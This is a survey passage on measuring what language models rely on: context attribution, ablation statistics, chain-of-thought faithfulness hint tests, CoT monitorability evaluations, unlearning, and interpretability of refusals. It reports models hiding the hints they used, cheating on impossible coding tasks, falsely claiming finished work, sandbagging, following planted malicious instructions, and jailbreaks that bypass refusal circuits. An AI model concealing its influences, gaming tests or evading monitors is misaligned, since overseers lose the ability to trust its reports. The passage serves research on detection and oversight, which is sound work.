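The researchers tested ContextCite on summaries and answers from two small open models. Deleting the sentences it scored highest lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods. One of these methods used attention weights, the numbers that control how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. It came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In another test, the researchers misled the model by hiding malicious instructions in the context. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source over 95% of the time.

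These scores measure influence, because they track whether the model would repeat its answer, not whether the answer is right. A sentence that supports the answer can still get a low score if the model would have recalled the fact without it.

Repeated information is a problem here too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sentences contain the same fact. For the two copies in the table, fitting the scores directly would give each document a weight of 25, which reveals the dependence but wrongly predicts that losing one copy will make the result worse. With ten copies, the method would miss the dependence almost entirely. A copy affects the result only when the other nine are missing, which occurs in 1 of 512 random versions, so its weight would be about 0.1, compared with a Shapley value of 5. Adding some versions that keep only a few sentences would help.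 Checking the fitted formula against versions left out of the fitting, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend, would also help.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of another. If a passage mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Deleting larger units, such as whole paragraphs, reduces this risk but shows less precisely which text the model depends on.

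Removing an input may not show its full effect when one part of the answer depends on another. For example, a model might read a birth year in a document, write it down and then work out the person's age. ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed while it scores the later part, so the document may get no credit for the age. The same would happen with a model that copies a fact into its chain of thought before answering. To measure the document's full effect, the experimenter has to let the model write its reasoning again after each removal.

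ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer, although the runs can take place in parallel. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to estimate the effect of removing each source with less computation, including running the tests on a smaller stand-in model, but smaller stand-ins matched the original model less closely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the fitted formula to single tokens.

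### How many questions a test needs

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it uses too few questions. If the two conditions use separate random samples of n questions each, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the uncertainty in their difference is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it exceeds two standard errors. At about 70% accuracy, each sample needs roughly 1,900 questions for a 3-point difference to reach that threshold. With samples of that size, the measured difference would exceed the threshold only about half the time when the true effect is 3 points, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Detecting the effect four times out of five takes about 3,700 questions in each sample.

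Using the same questions in both conditions, which is called pairing, can reduce these numbers considerably. Some questions are hard and others easy, but each question's difficulty now affects both scores. What matters is how many results change. If b is the share of questions that go from right to wrong after the removal and c is the share that go from wrong to right, then

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

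Suppose 6.5% of answers get worse and 3.5% get better. The difference is still 3 points, but reaching two standard errors now takes only about 440 questions. Pairing helps less when removing the input changes many answers in both directions. If 30% of the results changed, the same 3-point difference would require about 1,300 questions.

Random variation between runs also adds to b and c. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces it, but averaging can't make up for having too few questions. When Wei and colleagues ran their models three times, the scores typically varied by less than one point. But with about 478 questions in a set, the 95% margin of error was up to 4.5 points either way, because a different set of questions could have been easier or harder.

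When the effect is small, the estimate can depend heavily on which run we use for the score with the right article. On set B, GPT-5-mini scored 53.3% with the right article in the main experiment and 50.2% in a rerun for the comparison with wrong articles. It scored 47.7% without an article. Removing the article therefore lowers the score by 5.6 or 2.5 points, depending on the run.

Testing many removals also risks false alarms. If a developer deletes 40 lines of a system prompt one at a time and none has a real effect, about two will still appear to have one by the two-standard-error rule. Retesting just those lines on new questions would expose most of the false alarms.

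### What removal can't show on its own

Removing an input, however carefully, tests only the existing model and can't show whether it would have been better without the input from the start. On EpiQAL's set B, Mistral-7B's score fell from 78.9% with the article to 41.8% without it, a loss of 37 points. Qwen3-32B's fell from 74.3% to 48.1%, a loss of 26. Qwen may have lost less because it is more than four times as large and knows more epidemiology, and the two models probably differ in how readily they decline to answer. Mistral's larger loss is therefore not enough to show that training made it more dependent on documents.

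To settle the question for Mistral, we would need a never-given baseline, meaning a model of the same size with similar training but no practice at answering from documents. An operator deciding whether to pay for a backup search tool needs only the 37-point loss, but a developer deciding whether to change the training also needs the baseline.

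## Testing whether the model reports what it relied on

Removing an input reveals its influence, but only if researchers suspect that input and have the compute for extra runs. A model's explanation comes with the answer and might mention an influence that nobody thought to test. To find out how accurate these explanations are, researchers remove or replace an input and, if the answer changes, check whether the model's explanation mentioned that input.

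### The hint test

The usual version works with multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask a question and record the answer, for example C.
2. Ask it again with a planted hint that points to another option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor chose A.
3. Keep the question only if the answer changes to A.
4. Check whether the reasoning from the second run mentions the hint. Another model usually does the reading.

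The score is the share of kept questions on which the reasoning mentions the hint. Step 3 assumes that the hint caused the change, which isn't always true. A model guessing among four options would pick A a quarter of the time even if the hint had no effect, and reasoning that left out the hint would then be accurate.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that shortcuts in the context could bias a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning, according to *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025).

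Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes six kinds of hint, from a user's polite guess to a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When the models appeared to rely on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The article adds that these hints give the answer away, so a model can use one without reasoning.

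A replication in August 2026 covered thirty models, ten of them from Anthropic. Anthropic had written that the test no longer worked on its newer models because they hardly used the hints. In the replication, every model still followed some hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones.

All thirty models were also more likely to mention a wrong hint than a correct one. The median gap was about 34 points when the reasoning had to both mention and use the hint, and 21 points when any mention counted. Part of this gap comes from the test design, because a correct hint can change an answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and models sometimes get such a question right on a second try without help. Dropping every question that a model solved alone in any of five attempts reduced the gap to 19 points. A test with only wrong hints may therefore overstate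 how often a model discloses correct hints that it used, though most models had only a few dozen usable cases with correct hints.

The newer models' scores are hard to compare with the older models' scores because many companies now release only a summary of the reasoning. The replication had only summaries for the newest Claude models and for every GPT and Gemini model. A hint could appear in the full reasoning but not in the summary.

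The result also depends on which judge reads the reasoning. When two Claude models judged the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, the newer one counted far more hints as acknowledged. For this reason, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left hint tests out of their comparison of faithfulness measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

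### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A transformer's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so a few sentences can't describe all of it. Reasoning that omits the hint might still describe part of what produced the answer.

Researchers repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning failed it. They then replaced the failed reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had influenced those answers without mentioning the hint.

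Next, they sampled 128 responses per question to see whether the hint would turn up if the model had more chances to mention it. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or was a black square beside the suggested option, more samples made little difference for any of the three models.

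Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as evidence of incompleteness, but faithful@k rises with k for any model that ever mentions the hint. If each response has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, then

faithful@16 = 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

They reply that occasional, random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. That needn't follow either, because if a hint had a 0.1% chance of being mentioned in each response, the figure at k = 16 would be under 2%, which would look flat. The paper also suggests that tight length limits caused the omissions, but the experiment can't show this because sampling more responses doesn't make any of them longer.

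The judge is also unreliable. Only 36% of the responses it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it caught only 31% of the responses that mentioned the hint. The false alarms matter a great deal for faithful@k, because a single one among 16 responses counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on responses that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but they did not repeat the faithful@k test this way.

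Their best evidence comes from swapping the reasoning between runs. They measured the probability p of the hinted answer in different combinations:

direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Given that reasoning without the hint, the models were still more likely to choose the hinted answer. The hint had apparently shaped the reasoning, which then helped produce the answer.

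This supports their claim about the word "unfaithful", but it is of little use to an overseer. Suppose someone slips a false note into a patient's record and it changes the model's diagnosis. The model's reasoning might cite three real symptoms, all of which affected the answer, and omit the note. A doctor reading it would see a sound argument and have no reason to check the record. An overseer usually reads only one response, so it doesn't help that another fifteen might have mentioned the note. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of reporting, and they don't claim that all reasoning is faithful.

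### What a monitor can detect

OpenAI's researchers avoid the dispute by asking whether a reader can work out what influenced the model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specific property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. The monitor is usually another language model. Reasoning can be monitorable without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this can still follow the working.

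Their intervention evaluations extend the hint test. The model answers each question many times with an added piece of information and many times without it. The monitor reads a response and judges whether the information influenced the answer. The monitor is always told that the information was present, even when it wasn't, so it can't use its instructions to identify which group a response came from.

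Some of the additions are ordinary hints, but others are closer to real use. One is a patient's own diagnosis, added to a list of symptoms. Another identifies the user as the author of a story about a quarrel when the model is asked who was in the wrong. A third is a detail such as the user's gender, placed in the model's saved memory to test whether its advice on money or parenting changes.

Scoring the monitor is difficult because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least the difference, so the smallest share of hinted answers that it could have caused is

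minimum share = (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

The monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. If it flags fewer, its sensitivity is the share it flags divided by 0.71. The overall score also penalises false alarms:

score = sensitivity × √(share correctly cleared with the hint × share correctly cleared without it)

When the hint is present, the monitor should clear the answers that didn't match it. When the hint is absent, it should clear every answer. A monitor that flags half of the hinted answers and correctly clears 90% of the first group and 95% of the second scores √(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.65.

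Using the minimum share makes the test lenient. In this example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the rest, so the hint causes 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of those answers and still get the maximum sensitivity score. A monitor that flips a coin would score about 0.35 here, compared with the 0.25 that Guan and colleagues give for a random monitor, and it would score higher with a weaker hint. They recommend using questions on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, which brings the minimum share closer to the true share.

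The full set of tests has two other parts. In process evaluations, the model solves maths and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer, and the monitor looks for one of those routes in the reasoning. Outcome-property evaluations test for behaviour that should be visible in the result. For example, if a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated. However, it can be hard to guarantee that a task is impossible. When other researchers rebuilt these tasks in 2026, a model wrote a valid 93-character solution to a problem with a supposedly impossible limit of 96.

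With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, most of the models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's argument about incompleteness better than faithful@k does, because the length of the reasoning varied here. Guan and colleagues also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it cost more to run. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor its reasoning about them also helped.

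The exceptions were mostly simple acts. In one set of tasks the model's tools failed, and to lie, it only had to claim that it had finished the job. In some cases its written reasoning gave no sign of the lie, probably because such a short lie doesn't require any.

Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability overall, but one test seemed to show a decline late in training. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it showed dangerous knowledge. When Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets in April 2026, they explained that the model had nearly stopped sandbagging by that point in training. Most of the apparent cases were ordinary mistakes, and the monitor's score dropped because it was penalized for not detecting an intent to sandbag that the model didn't have.

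They corrected this by splitting the 30 responses in each group. They use the first 60% to check whether the hint's effect on a question exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and score the questions that qualify on the other 40%. Using the same responses for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect. Under the new rule, fewer than a tenth of the sandbagging questions qualified after step 600 of training, so they no longer report the later scores.

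The filter can also cause two models to be scored on different questions, because a hint may change one model's answer but not the other's. If a model rarely follows hints, few of its answers can be scored, and the questions that remain may be unusual. Small differences between models' scores are therefore hard to interpret.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning leaves the same knowledge in the model's weights, where the model can recall it. Tutek and colleagues tried to remove it from there as well. Their method starts with a question that the model has answered and explained:

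1. Split the reasoning into sentences.
2. For each sentence, train a fresh copy of the model to make that sentence less probable, in five rounds, while keeping the rest of its behaviour close to the original.
3. Ask the copy the question again and have it answer without any written reasoning.
4. If the answer changes for any sentence, count the reasoning as faithful.

To target factual knowledge, the training updates only one part of each feed-forward layer. On ARC-Challenge questions, unlearning a step lowered its probability in Llama-3-8B by 43% on average. Tutek and colleagues also checked whether unlearning a step affected the rest of the model's behavior. It left 98.3% of the answers to 20 other questions unchanged, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

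The researchers argue that if unlearning a sentence changes the model's answer, the model must have been using what the sentence expressed. If the answer stays the same, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had a second valid route to it. They therefore present the result as a lower bound on faithfulness.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested that last step with two controls. In one, the model unlearned an unrelated sentence of similar length from another question's reasoning. In the other, it unlearned the original sentence with its words shuffled. These are the percentages of questions on which Llama-3-8B's answer changed:

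| Questions | Original sentence | Unrelated sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

On average, unlearning unrelated sentences changed answers about 60% as often as unlearning the real ones, so the original figure is not a safe lower bound. In one case, the model stopped choosing eyeglasses as an object that refracts light after it unlearned a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

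This can happen even though over 98% of the other answers stayed the same, because the method gives each question many chances to change. Five sentences with five rounds of unlearning for each make 25 checks, and one changed answer is enough for the question to count as changed. If each check had an independent 1.7% chance of disturbing the answer, 35% of questions would change at least once. Real checks overlap heavily, so the true figure should be lower. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the control rates rose with the number of reasoning steps, which fits this explanation.

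Subtracting the control leaves 14.2 points for the unrelated sentence and 11.6 for the shuffled one. These remainders are only rough estimates of faithfulness, because some sentences disturb the weights more than others and a model might recover part of the meaning from shuffled words. The remainders were much smaller for a 70-billion-weight model, perhaps because larger models have more ways to reach an answer.

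The controls also weaken part of the case made by Zaman and Srivastava, who had used unlearning as another way to show that reasoning could be faithful without mentioning a hint. At least half of the eligible reasoning from Llama-3.2-3B passed their unlearning test, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues attribute a significant part of that model's high scores to side effects of the unlearning.

Even a perfect version of this measure would miss the influences that matter in a hint test, because it tests only the effect of unlearning what the reasoning states. It also reveals little about tasks that require written reasoning, since it measures changes in answers that the model gives without written reasoning.

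To learn what different measures of faithfulness reward, Sun and colleagues trained models on examples of the models' own reasoning that had scored highly on one measure, then tested them on the others. Training for the unlearning measure usually raised scores on tests that cut, corrupt or replace the reasoning. But training for one of those tests improved another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Models trained for the unlearning measure wrote more explicitly about relevant facts, while training for the other tests mostly made the reasoning and the final answer agree more. A company could therefore report better faithfulness on one measure without having improved on another.

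### Training a model to report what it relied on

Removing a hint can show whether it changed a model's answer, so the results can also be used to train models to report this correctly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without it. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and what the new answer would be.

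| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, though the answer changed in about half of the cases. Li and colleagues see the trained copy's lead over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But the lead on this task may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by just answering the question, while Llama has to predict another model's mistakes. The reports would still be useful in that case, but producing them wouldn't require the model to observe its own computation.

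Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to give this information to users as part of the answer. Each response ends with a line naming the supplied information that the answer relied on, or "none". To label a response, they remove the information and ask the question four more times:

- The information is influential if the original answer matches what it suggested and at most one of the four new answers does.
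- It is non-influential if the original answer doesn't match the suggestion, or if at least three of the new answers do.
- If the original answer matches and exactly two of the new ones do, the case isn't scored.

This rule is narrower than the general sense of influence, which covers any change in the output. If a user's bad suggestion changes the answer by prompting the model to correct it, the rule counts the suggestion as non-influential. Four reruns also give a noisy label. If a model would give the suggested answer 40% of the time without the suggestion, the rule will still call the suggestion influential in 48% of the cases where the model agrees with the user.

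Zhou and colleagues first tested eleven frontier models on questions that came with a user's suggestion. When the suggestion influenced the answer, nine models reported its influence only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini reported an influence in 71% of these cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases with influence and the accuracy on cases without it, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance.

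Their training method, CREDIT, keeps the model's own reasoning and answer and rewrites only the last line to match the label. It then fine-tunes the model on the result. The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. These are the results for user suggestions on new questions, before and after training:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Other suggestions wrongly credited |
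|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Shuffling the labels between training examples left Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning brought balanced accuracy to 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the only part the user sees.

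A very simple rule does nearly as well as the scores in the table, so they are less impressive than they look. Crediting the user whenever the answer matches the user's suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model seldom gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggested it. It is harder to tell whether the suggestion influenced the answer when the two match. On those cases the simple rule is at chance, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82.

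How far a user can trust the last line also depends on how often suggestions change the answer. If they changed one answer in five, a model with Qwen3-8B's error rates would be wrong in about 4% of the cases where it wrote "none", but in 39% of those where it credited the user. Nearly all of the false credits that Zhou and colleagues examined involved answers the model would have given anyway. Some responses also included a draft of the last line in their reasoning. After training, the last line contradicted the draft in 26% of these responses, up from 2%.

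What the models learned depended heavily on the kinds of information in the training data. When Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nobody. When it trained on all four kinds, it improved on two new ones, question metadata (by 0.24) and claims of expertise (by 0.11), although rewording them reduced the gains. It also improved on long passages that argued for a wrong answer. But when two sources disagreed and another AI's answer was the one that influenced the model, the trained Qwen models credited that answer only 8% to 9% of the time.

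The models hardly improved at reporting notes in the system prompt, with Qwen3-8B going from 0.62 to 0.63. Neither rewording the notes nor mentioning system prompts in the instruction helped. Zhou and colleagues did not include such notes in the training data, so it is unknown whether the models lacked practice or have a more general tendency not to report what is in their system prompts.

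## Tracing dependence inside the network

Anyone who has a model's weights can trace an input's effect through the network without relying on the model's own explanation. Most of the studies below use open models with up to about 20 billion weights, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of the largest commercial ones.

### Three tools

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in its context. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions to each state, and a feed-forward network then updates each state separately. The model predicts the next token from the final state at the last position, so an input can affect the answer only if information from it reaches that state.

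Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another to see whether the answer follows. To find where a model recalls the capital of France, an experimenter could:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "France", which makes the right answer much less likely.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but put back the saved state at one position and layer.
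4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

indirect effect = p(answer, damaged run with one state restored) − p(answer, damaged run)

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the first run, 0.10 in the damaged run and 0.60 after one state is restored. The indirect effect is 0.50, so restoring this one state recovers most of the 0.70 that the noise removed. Researchers call this causal mediation analysis, because the restored state may link the input to the answer.

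Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another. An attention head scores each earlier position and converts the scores into weights, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero. If the answer's probability then falls, the direct link mattered; otherwise, the information may have travelled through a third position.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states. The simplest kind takes the average state for questions the model answers "yes" and subtracts the average for those it answers "no". The result is a direction, and the probe scores a new state by how far it lies along that direction. Experimenters can also add the direction to the hidden states during a run to see whether the answer changes. They call this steering.

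A probe can show that information is present in a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. A probe might detect whether a maths problem has British or American spelling, even though the spelling makes no difference to the answer. The other tools intervene in the computation, so they provide better evidence of use.

### Memory and retrieved text

In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) used patching and knockout on two small models. They ran 1,209 factual prompts with and without a passage written by GPT-4. They focused on the last token of the subject's name, such as "France", because earlier research had found that stored facts have the most influence there.

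| | Llama-2 (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the subject token's indirect effect when a passage is added | about 10-fold | about 35-fold |
| Fall in answer probability when the subject is blocked, no passage | 20% | 25% |
| The same with a passage | under 5% | under 5% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models take a "shortcut" by relying on the passage and hardly use their parametric knowledge. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern, but largely the same team wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

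The figures show that the models could answer without recall when a passage was available, but not what would have happened if the passage had failed. When memory and the passage lead to the same answer, damaging one leaves the other available. A passage about France will also usually name France, so the model may still be able to read the name there when it is blocked in the question. Blocking the answer's token in the passage would show whether recall takes over.

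Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, separated the two sources by making them disagree. They studied ATLAS, a model trained together with its search system, on questions it could answer both with and without a passage. These are its answers when asked for the capital of Sweden:

| What the passage states | Answer | Probability |
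|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's capital | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became Italy's capital | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan is the capital (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan became well known in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan became well known (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |

ATLAS generally answered from the passage rather than from its memory. Farahani and Johansson used mediation analysis to identify two processes, one that judges whether the passage is relevant and one that copies the answer if it is. The fifth row suggests that the relevance judgment can be crude. The passage mentions Sweden but not capitals, yet ATLAS copied "Milan" from it with more confidence than from any other passage.

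Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, ran a layer-by-layer test on ordinary chat models. They recorded each model's answer without documents, then supplied either a passage that agreed with it or an edited one that supported a different answer. Llama-3.1-8B followed the edited passage on 64% of 113 questions and kept its own answer on 31%. On a second dataset, it followed the passage 94% of the time. How much a model uses its memory therefore depends heavily on the questions, and the 31% is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models barely use their memory.

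They then compared the hidden states at the end of the prompt after the two passages. They measured the size of the difference and its position along a single line, chosen because such differences varied most along it in a separate set of questions. The table gives their results for Llama. AUC is the probability that a random example of one choice scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the last two columns, they pushed the hidden states by equal amounts, either along the line or without regard to it.

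| Measure | Predicting which source the model follows (AUC) | Answers switched from memory to passage | Accuracy with agreeing passages after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the difference | 0.960 | 0 of 110 | 70.1% |
| Position along the line | 0.593 | 24 of 110 | 97.8% |

The measure that best predicted the choice did not help change it. Pushing the hidden states along the line changed the choice in the middle and late layers but had almost no effect in the early ones. Comparing the scores the model gave the two candidate answers predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.992, so prediction did not require hidden states.

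The push also affected longer answers. In paragraphs written by another model, OLMo-2, the share of claims that followed the passage rose from 12.5% to 51.0%, or fell to 4.2% when Yu and colleagues pushed the other way. But the method can't identify where an answer came from when memory and the passage agree.

### Safety decisions and the chat template

The last part of a chat template marks the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's reply. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six chat models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, decide to refuse harmful requests using information from this part of the template or directly from the request.

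The experiment paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. In the harmful run, it replaced the values that attention heads read at the template positions with values from the harmless run. A separate test replaced the values at the request positions instead. A probe on the final state estimated whether the model was about to comply. The probe separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy.

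Replacing the template values moved the models strongly towards complying, even when the researchers changed only a few important heads. Replacing the request's values had much less effect, and in most models a large difference remained no matter how many heads the researchers changed.

The template is always the same, so any information about harm at those positions must have come from the request. The template positions seem to collect this information, and the last position then reads it. Leong and colleagues call this a shortcut, although a model has to gather the information somewhere before answering. The weakness is that if the information doesn't reach these positions, little else seems to trigger a refusal. In Llama-3-8B, the signs of harm there were much weaker when a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's refusals) succeeded than when one failed.

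To detach the safety decision from the template, Leong and colleagues used probes from the template positions to check the response as the model wrote it. When a probe detected harm, they added the harm direction to the hidden state, which triggered a refusal. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rates of three jailbreak methods fell from 62–94% to 0–12%. The method doesn't change the weights, so the learned shortcut remains, and they present it as a proof of concept.

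*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through a response, the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. Probes on those tokens detected harm with over 99.5% accuracy, better than probes on the last token the model had written. The inserted tokens evidently make the information easy to read, but this doesn't show that the model was using it while writing.

Removing the template can suggest less dependence than patching it does. In Budathoki and colleagues' tests, leaving out the template's markers raised the original Gemma model's harmful compliance by only about four points. If refusals depended entirely on the template positions, the increase should have been much larger. Without the markers, the model may collect the same information at the last words of the request. Patching keeps the usual collecting point but fills it with misleading values, so the model is less likely to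 use another.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to look for answers that a model had reached before it wrote any reasoning. They gave five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights four kinds of two-choice question. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicted the answer the model would give after reasoning. These are averages over the five models:

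| Task | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 9.4 | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.748 |

The probes did best on the two tasks where reasoning helped least, as we would expect if the models could answer those questions without reasoning. But the relationship isn't close. Reasoning helped about equally on sports and logic, yet the probes did much better on sports. On the logic task, reasoning helped Gemma-2-9B the most, by 24 points, but its probe also had the highest AUC, 0.878. Some information about the eventual answer was apparently available before the reasoning, but the model couldn't answer reliably without writing out its reasoning.

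Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the answer. In the larger models, it did this far more often than equally strong steering in unrelated directions. Sometimes the output included a made-up fact that fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

Cox and colleagues take the second pattern as a sign that the model's answer need not depend on its written reasoning. However, they steered every token the model wrote, including the answer, so steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. In the one reasoning model they tested, probes predicted the answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

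An answer that a probe can read early can also still change. On the anachronism questions, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in any model, but replacing it with misleading reasoning reversed more than half of them in every model. The models often followed altered reasoning even though they could mostly answer these questions without any.

### Confidence after a corrupted step

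To see how much a corrupted step lowers a model's confidence, Ye and colleagues used logits, the network's scores for possible next tokens. They corrupted one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and compared the right answer's lead over its closest rival:

lead = (score of the right answer − highest score of any other token) ÷ typical spread of the model's scores

loss of lead = 100 × (lead with intact reasoning − lead with corrupted reasoning) ÷ size of the lead with intact reasoning

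A value of 100 means the lead has disappeared, and a negative value means it has grown. PrOntoQA is a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures.

| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Gemma solved 99% of the logic puzzles when the reasoning was intact, yet corrupting a step made it more confident of the right answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that it had reached the answer independently and that the reasoning interfered. This is less certain because the corrupted version also had steps deleted, which made it shorter. The deletion also complicates the high scores on GSM8K, because the deleted steps include the one that calculates the final result. Those scores may mostly reflect the models' need for the missing steps, whether or not the corrupted number misled them.

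This helps explain an apparent conflict with Jia and Mu's results from planting errors. In their GSM8K test, a changed number led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong final answer only 3.9% of the time. Jia and Mu let the model continue writing, so it could correct the error, while Ye and colleagues required an immediate answer.

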